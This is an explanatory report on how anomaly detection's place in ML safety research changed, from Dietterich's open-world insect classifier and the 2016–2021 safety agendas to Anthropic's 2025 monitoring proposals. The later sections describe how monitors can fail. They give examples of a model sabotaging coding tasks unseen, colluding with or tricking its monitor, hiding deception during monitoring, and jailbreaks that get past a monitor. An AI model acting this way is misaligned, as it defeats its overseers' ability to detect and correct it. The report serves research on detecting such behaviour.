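# The Changing Place of Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning Safety Research

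## What anomaly detection is and what it was meant to do for safety

Anomaly detection scores how unusual something is compared with reference data and flags whatever passes a threshold. Factories use it to find defective parts and banks use it to find fraud. From about 2015, machine learning safety researchers wanted to use it more generally, as an alarm that goes off when an AI system is in a situation its designers never prepared it for.

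A project at Oregon State University shows why such an alarm seemed necessary. In *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk looking back on his group's work, Dietterich (2024) describes an attempt to judge the health of freshwater streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects, and the team trained an image classifier that named the right group about 90% of the time. But a net dragged through a real stream also brings up leaves, trash and other species, and the United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects. Shown a leaf, the classifier would still name one of its 54 groups, sometimes with high confidence. In 2011 the team estimated that rejecting low-confidence images would give an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that at the cutoff where the two error rates are equal, the system would reject a fifth of the familiar insects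 and accept a fifth of the unfamiliar items. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first solving this problem.

Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) report in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* that current animal classifiers, the largest of which covers about 2,000 species, are still overconfident when shown a species that was not in their training data.

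Safety agendas published between 2015 and 2022 included anomaly detection, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program on novelty. Many later plans gave priority to interpretability research, AI control and evaluation. Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by examining its internal computation. AI control consists of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies, usually before deployment. Anomaly detection now has a smaller, disputed role. This report examines what changed, why, and whether the change was justified.

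### Terms that overlap

Several research communities worked on versions of the stream problem under different names.

| Term | Meaning | In the stream project |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A case that departs from what the reference data define as normal | A leaf among photographs of insects |
| Novelty | A situation that breaks the assumptions behind a system's design or training | The sample holds things outside the 54 groups |
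| Distribution shift | A difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use | Lab photographs in training, murky field photographs in use |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Anomaly detection in which the reference data are the model's training distribution | Flagging any image unlike the training images |
| Open-set recognition | Classifying known categories while rejecting items from categories absent in training | Naming the stoneflies and rejecting the beetles |

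Novelty is the broadest of these terms. Dietterich's examples include COVID appearing in chest X-rays and a one-wheeled electric board in front of a self-driving car. They also include a flat tire, which changes how the car responds to steering without putting a new object in front of the camera.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey meant to bring the separate literatures together, divides distribution shift into two kinds. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not the set of correct labels, as when someone photographs a familiar stonefly under a yellow lamp. Semantic shift introduces new labels, as when a beetle appears in the photographs. Most work on OOD detection looks for semantic shift, because people generally expect a good classifier to handle covariate shift.

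On that reading, OOD detection and open-set recognition are nearly the same task. Yang and colleagues trace much of the difference to how researchers build their tests. In open-set recognition, they usually split one dataset by category, such as by training on six handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. In OOD detection, they train on one dataset, such as images of animals and vehicles, and take the unknowns from another, such as images of house numbers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a later survey, also gives the test setup as the main difference.

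Huo and colleagues object to merging the two completely. A camera that takes daylight photographs may switch to infrared at night, and the infrared images look nothing like the training data. A detector of unusual images would reject them all, even though they show familiar animals that the system should identify. The right behavior depends on the application. Yang and colleagues point out that in medical imaging, designers may want a model to refuse any image that differs from its training data, even if it shows a familiar disease.

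### From reference data to a safe action

A detector starts from reference data, which define what counts as normal. A beetle, for example, is an anomaly to a stonefly classifier but ordinary in a museum's beetle collection. A scoring rule then scores each new case by how far it departs from the reference data, and the system compares that score with a threshold. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), an interview-based article for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes the remaining steps, in which a score above the threshold raises an alarm and the alarm triggers a safety action that the designers chose in advance.

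Choosing the threshold is hard because nobody has labeled examples of everything unfamiliar. Dietterich's team instead used a large unlabeled sample from where the system would be used, such as images from cars on many highways, and an estimate of how much of the sample was unfamiliar. For example, suppose a sample of 1,000 objects contains about 100 unfamiliar ones, and a threshold flags 135 objects. If the same threshold flags 4% of familiar objects in labeled training data, it should flag about 36 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample. The other 99 alarms must then come from unfamiliar objects, so the threshold catches about 99% of them. According to Kumar, the team could guarantee a chosen detection rate with high probability, provided that the estimated share of unfamiliar objects was not too low.

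The fallback might be to stop, carry on more cautiously, or ask a human. In Kumar's example, a self-driving car that detects an anomaly slows down and pulls off the road. But stopping is not always safe. If the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and a human may not have time to answer a request for help. Dietterich offers only the rule of thumb that removing energy from a system is generally a good idea. For systems that plan ahead, his team also intended to apply the detector to predicted situations, so that the alarm would come before the car or robot reached a state it could not handle.

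Anomaly detection is appealing for safety because it can catch hazards that nobody foresaw. Engineers normally list the known hazards and keep a margin around each one. The designers of an anomaly detector instead describe normal operation, and the detector can raise an alarm for an unlisted hazard if it looks different enough.

### Two scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a number that every ordinary classifier already produces. The last layer of a classifier computes one value $z_c$, a logit, for each class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them:

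$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier can only label insects as stoneflies, caddisflies or mayflies. A clear photograph of a stonefly gives logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. A beetle gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, with exponentials of 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, so its MSP is 7.4/11.1, or 0.67. The anomaly score is 1 minus the MSP, which is 0.06 for the stonefly and 0.33 for the beetle. A threshold of 0.2 accepts the stonefly and flags the beetle. Another beetle with logits of 4, 1 and 0 would pass as a stonefly.

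The second score looks one step further back, at the activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations $f(x)$ from the layer just before the logits. From the training data they compute the average activations $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, squared and with a minus sign, so that higher values mean more normal:

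$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where normal cases vary little. For example, a network might have just two activations, uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The average activations are (0, 0) for stoneflies and (10, 0) for mayflies. Because the activations are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to dividing each squared difference by its variance and adding the results.

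An image at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4 from the stoneflies and 36/4 = 9 from the mayflies, so its score is −4. An image at (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16 from the stoneflies and 41 from the mayflies, so its score is −16. In straight-line distance, the second image is closer to the stonefly average, 2 units away instead of 4. But it differs from that average in a direction where stoneflies vary very little, so a detector that flags squared distances above 9 would flag the second image and accept the first.

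### How researchers grade a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags. Both this rate and the share of anomalies that the detector catches depend on the threshold. Suppose four normal cases have anomaly scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three anomalies have scores of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.30 catches two of the three anomalies and wrongly flags one of the four normal cases, a false alarm rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 catches all three anomalies but doubles the false alarm rate to 50%.

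Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal case. The example's 3 anomalies and 4 normal cases form 12 pairs. The anomaly at 0.15 outranks two normal cases, the one at 0.35 outranks three, and the one at 0.60 outranks all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

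Because AUROC measures only ranking, a confidence score can be badly wrong in absolute terms and still be useful. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits tended to get even higher confidence scores.

A deployed system, however, has to run at one threshold, so its false alarm rate at that threshold matters. Where anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even when that rate is low. A detection rate can also mislead when it is reported without the false alarm rate. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) asked twelve general-purpose models that process both images and text to identify insects, and to answer "Unknown" when uncertain. On rare and possibly undescribed species, the models correctly answered "Unknown" 55% to 88% of the time. The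 three models that tied for the highest rate named a species for at most 5% of the familiar insects, so their false alarm rates were at least 95% if each "Unknown" counts as an alarm. GPT-4.1 had the lowest detection rate, 55%, and a false alarm rate of 39%.

The AUROC also depends on how closely the unfamiliar cases resemble the familiar ones. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of insect recognition, tested a refined version of the Mahalanobis score. It reached an AUROC of 0.974 on unknown insects that were not moths, but 0.880 on unknown local species, which may share wing shapes, textures and colors with the known ones. The study's own method, which also trains on photographs of additional species outside the known set, reached 0.991 and 0.958, respectively.

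### Where to look for anomalies

The most direct place to look for anomalies is the input. Dietterich describes an early example from 1992, a self-driving van called NavLab. Its neural network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also reconstructed the image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the scene was unlike the training scenes and that the steering angle should not be trusted.

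Another place is inside the model. The Mahalanobis score above works on activations, so it can detect only differences the network has learned to represent. Dietterich argues that image classifiers mostly register the absence of familiar features, not the presence of strange ones. On his account, a classifier would still label an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it ignores the wings.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging cases where a model produces an output for unusual internal reasons, which may show up in its activations even if the input and output look normal. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a particular property, so whoever trains it must choose that property beforehand and usually needs labeled examples of it. An anomaly detector can in principle work with only examples of normal operation.

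The last place to look for anomalies is behavior over time, where a single observation may reveal nothing. Yang and colleagues note an older distinction between point anomalies, which are odd on their own, contextual anomalies, which are odd only given the circumstances, and collective anomalies, which are odd only as a group. An AI agent that reads a password file, compresses a folder and opens a network connection might have an ordinary reason for each step, but the sequence could still be one that never occurs in its normal work.

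A monitor can have a full record of measurements and still miss a dangerous event. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car must stay at least two meters away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car's log shows that it stayed two meters away. To detect this near miss, a monitor would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

To detect gradual or lasting changes, statisticians compare the most recent batch of observations with the previous batch and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Larger batches make smaller changes detectable but delay the alarm.

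## Research agendas from 2015 to 2022

### Dietterich's project on unknown unknowns

Dietterich's group turned the problem of the unfamiliar insect into a general AI safety project, "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". The Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for it through a grant program funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

In the proposal, which Kumar reprints, the group describes how AI research widened its scope. Early researchers worked on chess and theorem proving, where they knew all the rules. From the 1980s, researchers used probability theory to handle "known unknowns", such as a sensor that gives a wrong reading 5% of the time. The project was about "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's designers never modeled.

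A conventional planner picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Dietterich's group wanted a planner to rule out unsafe actions before maximizing utility. Suppose a delivery robot's planner assigns a value of 10 to a shortcut and 8 to the usual route. If the shortcut leads through a place unlike anything in the training data, the estimate of 10 is unreliable, and the robot should take the usual route or ask a person. The group also wanted systems to monitor as many variables as possible, because a detector cannot flag a change in something it does not measure.

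For classifiers, the group planned to build on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The method measures how badly each candidate label fits a new case and compares that with how badly the correct labels fit held-out examples. For 95% coverage, it drops a label only if it fits worse than the correct labels did in about 95% of those examples. The remaining set contains the correct label about 95% of the time if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A beetle shown to a stonefly classifier breaks that assumption, and the ideal output would be an empty set because no label is correct.

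Early tests showed that existing methods were far from that ideal. Conformal prediction reached its stated accuracy on familiar classes, but on unfamiliar ones a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, became more confident in its wrong labels as the training set grew. The group saw a similar effect when it trained a neural network on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on images from the video game NetHack. The performance of dedicated anomaly detectors rose quickly, needing only 500 to 2,000 examples, but sometimes fell as more data was added. The group had a theory for the fast rise but was still studying the decline.

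The project also produced the method for choosing a threshold from an unlabeled sample. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk, set out the mathematics. Let $F_0(u)$ be the share of familiar cases with an anomaly score of at most $u$, $F_m(u)$ the same share for the unlabeled sample, and $F_a(u)$ the same share for unfamiliar cases. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample is unfamiliar, then

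$$F_a(u)=\frac{F_m(u)-(1-\alpha)\,F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

At the threshold, $F_a$ is the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector misses. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 objects were unfamiliar ($\alpha$ = 0.1). Of the whole sample, 86.5% scored below the threshold ($F_m$ = 0.865), as did 96% of the familiar objects. The miss rate was therefore (0.865 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1, or 1%. But dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies any sampling error. If the true value of $F_m$ were 0.875, the miss rate would be 11%.

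The method therefore needs a great deal of data when unfamiliar cases are rare. Dietterich's theorem requires both the labeled and the unlabeled sample to contain at least

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the miss rate may exceed its target and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With both set to 0.05, each sample needs about 315,000 cases if 10% of the unlabeled cases are unfamiliar, and about 35 million if 1% are. These are worst-case figures, and a good threshold may need far fewer cases in practice. The guarantee also covers only missed anomalies, so a detector that satisfies it may still raise many false alarms.

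The data also do not, in general, determine $\alpha$. Dietterich reported that, under reasonable assumptions, his group could estimate a value that was very probably a lower bound on $\alpha$. But the guarantee needs an upper bound, because an underestimate sets the threshold too high.

### Alarms in high-reliability organizations

Even a perfect anomaly detector is of little use if nobody responds well to its warnings. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on research by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators on "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous technology and avoid accidents. These researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and found that people there look constantly for signs of failure, resist simple explanations, keep track of what is happening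 and practice recovering from errors. In a crisis, the person who can solve the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. Dietterich argued that in high-risk applications, an AI system and the people around it must together work like such an organization.

Anomaly detection helps in looking for signs of failure. People in high-reliability organizations assume that their system has failure modes nobody has seen yet, and they treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms of those failure modes. An alarm should therefore trigger an investigation as well as a safety action.

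In his 2021 talk, Dietterich graded existing methods on how well they could do what such an organization does, both in AI systems alone and in teams of people and AI.

| Task | AI system alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining anomalies and near misses | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

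The grades are one expert's informal judgment, but he had worked on anomaly detection for years. He considered detection fairly advanced and saw larger gaps in what should happen after an alarm. In a team, the detector should also detect unusual behavior by the team's human members.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Anomaly detection had a much smaller place in the best-known agenda of the period. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They listed five research problems:

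- avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective but defeats its purpose
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking every action costs too much
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors
- robustness to distributional change

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists anomaly detection among the fields potentially relevant to distributional change, along with change detection, hypothesis testing and transfer learning, but does not include it as one of its five main problems.

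"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) described how a robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash an office pet with soap. The paper called for a model that often performs well in a new setting and can also detect "when it is performing badly" so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. An anomaly detector can help with this detection only indirectly, because a model may handle a strange input correctly and make a mistake on an ordinary one.

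Most of the methods that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses for handling changes in inputs are not anomaly detectors. Some assume that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Engineers can then estimate performance in the new setting by weighting each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Suppose 90% of a speech system's training recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, and the system gets 2% of the clean recordings and 30% of the noisy ones wrong. Its average error is 4.8%. If half of the recordings in use are noisy, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for clean recordings and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for noisy ones, and the weighted error is 16%.

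If the training data included no noisy recordings, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The method therefore fails for the kind of novelty Dietterich had in mind. Amodei and colleagues also object that nobody can test the underlying assumption, so the system could fail without warning. They consider models that assume less about how the world changes, but note that researchers had developed these mostly in econometrics and that the models might suit only simple situations.

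One method that assumes less is unsupervised risk estimation, which estimates a model's error rate from unlabeled data. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no question, make errors independently, and have the same error rate $e$ below one half. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Agreement of 82% implies an error rate of 10%. If agreement falls to 58% in a new setting, the error rate has risen to 30%. Amodei and colleagues thought that such methods might work even after very large changes, because they only have to report a high risk, not find the right answers. The estimate can be wrong if the errors are not independent. Two models that make the same mistakes will agree, so the estimated error rate will stay low.

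The last approach Amodei and colleagues discussed is to train on many distributions in the hope that the model will also cope with a new one. One of them had seen this work in speech recognition. They still thought it was probably important to predict when an input is too novel for the model to handle. As a test, they proposed building a speech system that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented recordings, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

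"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left open what a system should do after it detects a problem. The system could ask a person if there is time, but for a complex task its designers may not know what it should ask. Control theorists had methods for falling back on a cautious policy, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these with detecting unfamiliar situations. They also suggested that an agent could gather more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room, or could first try a dangerous chemical reaction under controlled conditions. They described the question of how to respond as mostly unexplored.

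### A test that gave no credit for detection

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, turned eight safety problems into simple computer games on a grid. One game, "lava world", tests how an agent handles distribution shift. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. After training, the researchers move the bridge one cell up or down.

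"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Each trained for a million steps in a grid where a bridge crossed lava. When the bridge was moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

A perfect anomaly detector would not have raised these scores by itself. The agent could only move left, right, up or down, and could not stop the episode or call for help. An agent that detected the moved bridge and stayed safely in place by pushing against a wall would have scored −100, worse than the two agents that failed. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does nothing can score below one that reaches its goal unsafely. They suggested agents that sense the lava and steer around it, agents that keep a wide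 margin from danger, and better estimates of uncertainty, which is the only one of the three remedies close to anomaly detection.

Leike and colleagues also argued that specification problems should probably have higher priority than robustness problems. In a robustness problem, the reward correctly reflects what the designers want, so an agent that becomes more robust earns more reward. In a specification problem, the reward itself is wrong, and nothing in training pushes the agent to correct it. Their argument has a gap, though, because training rewards robustness only to the changes an agent meets in training. For example, an agent that always finds a bridge in the same place has no incentive to prepare for it to be moved.

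### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

Anomaly detection became much more prominent in 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and listed anomaly detection first under monitoring. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) gives two reasons for studying anomaly detection. One is Dietterich's argument that if high-reliability organizations come to run powerful AI systems, their operators will need warnings of potential hazards. A detector must catch most anomalies and raise few false alarms, or the operators will develop alarm fatigue and stop paying attention. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches all 100 at a false alarm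 rate of 1% also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the operators must check about 100 alarms for each real case.

The other reason for studying anomaly detection was misuse. People might use AI for social manipulation, cyberattacks or research on new weapons, and they have an incentive to invent new strategies because familiar ones are easier to block. A filter trained on past misuse may miss a new strategy, but an anomaly detector might flag it because it is unusual. The detector could then trigger a fail-safe and refer the case to a person. However, harmless new uses are also unusual, so the argument depends on being able to tell which flagged cases are harmful.

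Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that the methods still needed much improvement. They thought the central problem was that networks had difficulty learning representations that work for previously unseen anomalies. Detectors for large images could not even reliably recognize random noise as anomalous if they had not seen it in training. Malicious users might also use AI to evade detection. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors that work in real settings such as malware detection and biosafety, and that separate negligible nuisances from real hazards. They also wanted detectors to identify the source of an anomaly. Dietterich had given explanation a grade of D the same year.

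*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, rates anomaly detection highly. An appendix lists 12 research problems and five kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, hazards that emerge as systems grow, rare extreme events, and adversaries or deception. It credits only anomaly detection with reducing exposure or vulnerability to all five. It also gives each problem up to three points each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The paper calls these scores a rough sketch and does not add them up. Added together, they give anomaly detection eight of nine points, level with machine learning for cybersecurity and ahead of the other ten problems. Anomaly detection must therefore have scored at least two for tractability, and a two stands for steady, reliable progress. That score was optimistic, because the field's detectors had trouble with random noise.

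The paper also suggested that anomaly detectors could help spot deceptive models. A model trained to earn the approval of human raters might do so by misleading them, and a detector might flag the change in its behavior as unusual and help people decide when to stop it. But the paper warned that capable models could hide their deception from monitors. It cited simulated digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" during monitoring and behaved differently afterwards, and Volkswagen cars designed to get past emissions tests. The detector would need a reference sample of honest behavior, because otherwise it might treat deception as normal.

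Other parts of the same agenda resemble the work that later plans put first. Hendrycks and colleagues called for tools to inspect models for hidden behavior and for a regularly updated set of tests for hazardous capabilities, such as writing illegal content or running malicious code. The 2021 agenda listed both under monitoring, alongside anomaly detection.

### Hendrycks's comment on existential risk

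The agenda barely mentions the most extreme dangers that Hendrycks had in mind. He explained why in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter. He and his coauthors were writing for machine learning researchers in general, and feared that talk of human extinction or artificial general intelligence would put many of them off, so they left existential risks implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

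Hendrycks wrote in a comment that he would have liked to discuss at length how anomaly detection is "an indispensable tool for reducing x-risks" (existential risks). He named risks from engineered microorganisms, deceptive AI systems, and "black balls", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for inventions that would devastate civilization by default. He also mentioned AI systems that game their objectives, systems that have gone rogue, and malicious users who might misalign a model.

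The comment shows how much weight he gave to anomaly detection, but it only lists uses and does not explain how a detector would find something such as a deceptive model. Researchers later tried to do this with mechanistic anomaly detection.

Hendrycks's strategy may also have influenced the choice of problems. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought they would join only if they could make steady progress on problems that also mattered in the near term. Anomaly detection fitted this plan well because academics were already studying it. He said that he and his coauthors had avoided a broad call for interpretability and had chosen narrower transparency problems, such as making models honest, that seemed more tractable and more neglected.

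### How widely other researchers shared this view

The related-work section of *Unsolved Problems* briefly describes four earlier agendas. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the 2015 research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark covered robustness, machine ethics and the economic effects of AI. They say a 2016 agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, covered topics similar to those of *Concrete Problems*. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues set out a plan for reward modeling, in which a system learns its objective from human feedback, and also stressed adversarial training and uncertainty estimation. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 agenda considered safety with multiple stakeholders. None of these descriptions mentions anomaly detection. They are too short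 to show that the agendas left it out, but they do not suggest that it was a leading topic.

The strongest support for prioritizing anomaly detection came from Dietterich and Hendrycks, who had worked together. Dietterich's 2021 talk names Hendrycks among his student collaborators, and Hendrycks co-authored the 2018 paper on the threshold guarantee. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Dietterich's note when they introduce high-reliability organizations, and they thank him for feedback. The two agendas are therefore not independent judgments that anomaly detection deserved priority.

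Hendrycks continued to make the case for anomaly detection in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written with Mantas Mazeika. The paper includes a questionnaire about how a piece of research bears on existential risk, with anomaly detection as one of the worked examples. The answers distinguish anomaly detection, which is mainly about unknown unknowns, from active learning, which selects cases a model is unsure about for labeling and is mainly about known unknowns. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that human vigilance is not enough for some tasks, such as spotting intruders in computer networks at scale, and that automated detectors could eventually surpass people in both quality and scale.

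## Research agendas, paper counts and expert surveys since 2023

Since 2023, anomaly detection has lost the leading place it had in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, though it still appears in safety plans. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) divides safety research into 11 approaches, none of which is anomaly detection or monitoring. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) includes anomaly detection as one of three ways to monitor a model. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, mentions it as one use of a small mathematical research program.

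A few researchers still start from distribution shift. One is Benjamin Plaut, whom Arb Research lists under the safety of reinforcement learning.

| Source | Names anomaly detection? | Heading | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Monitoring | Warn operators of unforeseen hazards and new kinds of misuse |
| Delaney and colleagues, 2024 | No, but they mention recognizing unusual situations | Robustness | Trigger a fail-safe |
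| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | AI control | Find dangerous inputs that another monitor misses |
| Arb Research, 2025 | Yes, in its mechanistic form | Heuristic explanations | Predict when a novel input will lead to extreme behavior |
| Plaut | Yes, as one name for detecting distribution shift | Detecting distribution shift or uncertainty | Make an agent ask for help or act cautiously |

Anthropic and Plaut recommend research, whereas Delaney and colleagues and Arb Research mainly describe what other people are doing.

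### Anthropic's three kinds of monitoring

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe research they thought was important, then sorted the answers. It calls the result a "tasting menu" and warns that it is neither complete nor a list of the team's own projects. The team lacks the capacity to work on many of the directions, so an entry shows that someone at the company thought a problem was worth solving, but does not necessarily mean that anyone there was working on it.

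A developer can give three reasons for believing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system lacks the ability, it is aligned with what people want, or safeguards can stop it even if it tries. In 2025 Anthropic relied mainly on its models' lack of ability. AI control focuses on safeguards and suits systems that could cause a catastrophe if left unguarded but are not capable enough to get past a careful developer's restrictions.

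In behavioral monitoring, one AI system reads another's inputs and outputs. The main worry is that the monitor will fail in exactly the cases where the model misbehaves, because the model has tricked the monitor or the two are colluding. If a model sabotages 20 of 10,000 coding tasks, and the monitor misses all 20 but judges every other task correctly, the monitor is 99.8% accurate but has caught none of the sabotage.

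In activation monitoring, a probe reads the model's activations, for example to tell whether the model is writing secure or insecure code. Anthropic considers this promising because activations correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model cannot easily control them. But developers who have no real examples of a model's dangerous outputs must train the probe on artificial ones. Distribution shift is therefore still a concern, now because it may cause the probe to fail on real dangerous outputs.

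Anomaly detection is also useful because many monitors learn from labeled examples of good and bad behavior, and developers may not know beforehand what a dangerous failure will look like.

Anthropic gives the example of a model deployed with a monitor for some kind of harmful behavior. The monitor should catch typical cases but may miss a rare jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. An anomaly detector running beside the monitor flags inputs that are far out of distribution. People label these inputs, and developers use the labels to improve the monitor.

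This is less demanding than triggering an alarm that stops the system. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and the detector flags the 1,000 most unusual. If 30 of them are jailbreaks that the monitor missed, the developers gain 30 training examples, and the 970 false alarms take up only reviewers' time. Blocking all 1,000 would have turned away 970 legitimate users.

The drawback is a delay, during which the first 30 jailbreaks get through. The detector may also classify a jailbreak in ordinary language as normal, in which case both safeguards miss it. Even so, Anthropic considers it plausible that existing anomaly detection techniques, applied to activations, already work well enough for tasks like this one.

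Anthropic's more ambitious proposal is to search for inputs on which two models differ greatly. A strong model may have learned something that a weak model has not, and may therefore behave in a way the weak model would not predict. Automatically detecting inputs where this happens would show people where the stronger model is doing something new. Anthropic knew of no earlier work on this problem.

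The proposal does not include a way to measure the difference. One simple option would be to compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$s(x,y)=\log_{10}\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the strong model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a change in a program and the weak model assigns it 0.0002, the score is 3. If both models assign it 0.0002, the score is 0, even though the change is rare. The weak model replaces the reference data. But people build stronger models to do things weaker models cannot, so a correct proof and a well-hidden security flaw could both score 3. The people who have to tell them apart may not understand the output either.

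The recommendations also suggest why unfamiliar inputs now seem less alarming. Dietterich's insect classifier was wrong about every object outside its training categories, but Anthropic observes that leading language models generally behave well even on unusual prompts they were not trained on, perhaps because they have adopted the persona of a helpful assistant. If a model handles most unfamiliar inputs well, an unusual input is weaker evidence that something will go wrong. The detector in the jailbreak example therefore looks for gaps in what the monitor has learned.

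### Agendas built on distribution shift and on explanation

Plaut argues that many safety failures are failures of generalization. Developers would presumably not deploy a system that did harm in training, so if it does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. He applies the argument to deception too, because if a model behaves well only while people supervise it, the end of supervision is a distribution shift. He accepts that some failures do not fit, such as those already present in training, or harm that several agents cause together although each is safe alone.

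More training cannot always solve the problem. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients, and then encounters a counter with a vase on it. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or irrelevant, so no learning method could find the answer in them. Adding vases to the training data would fix this case, but other new situations will keep arising. People also cannot check every action of every agent in time. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help or act cautiously, much as Dietterich's group had proposed.

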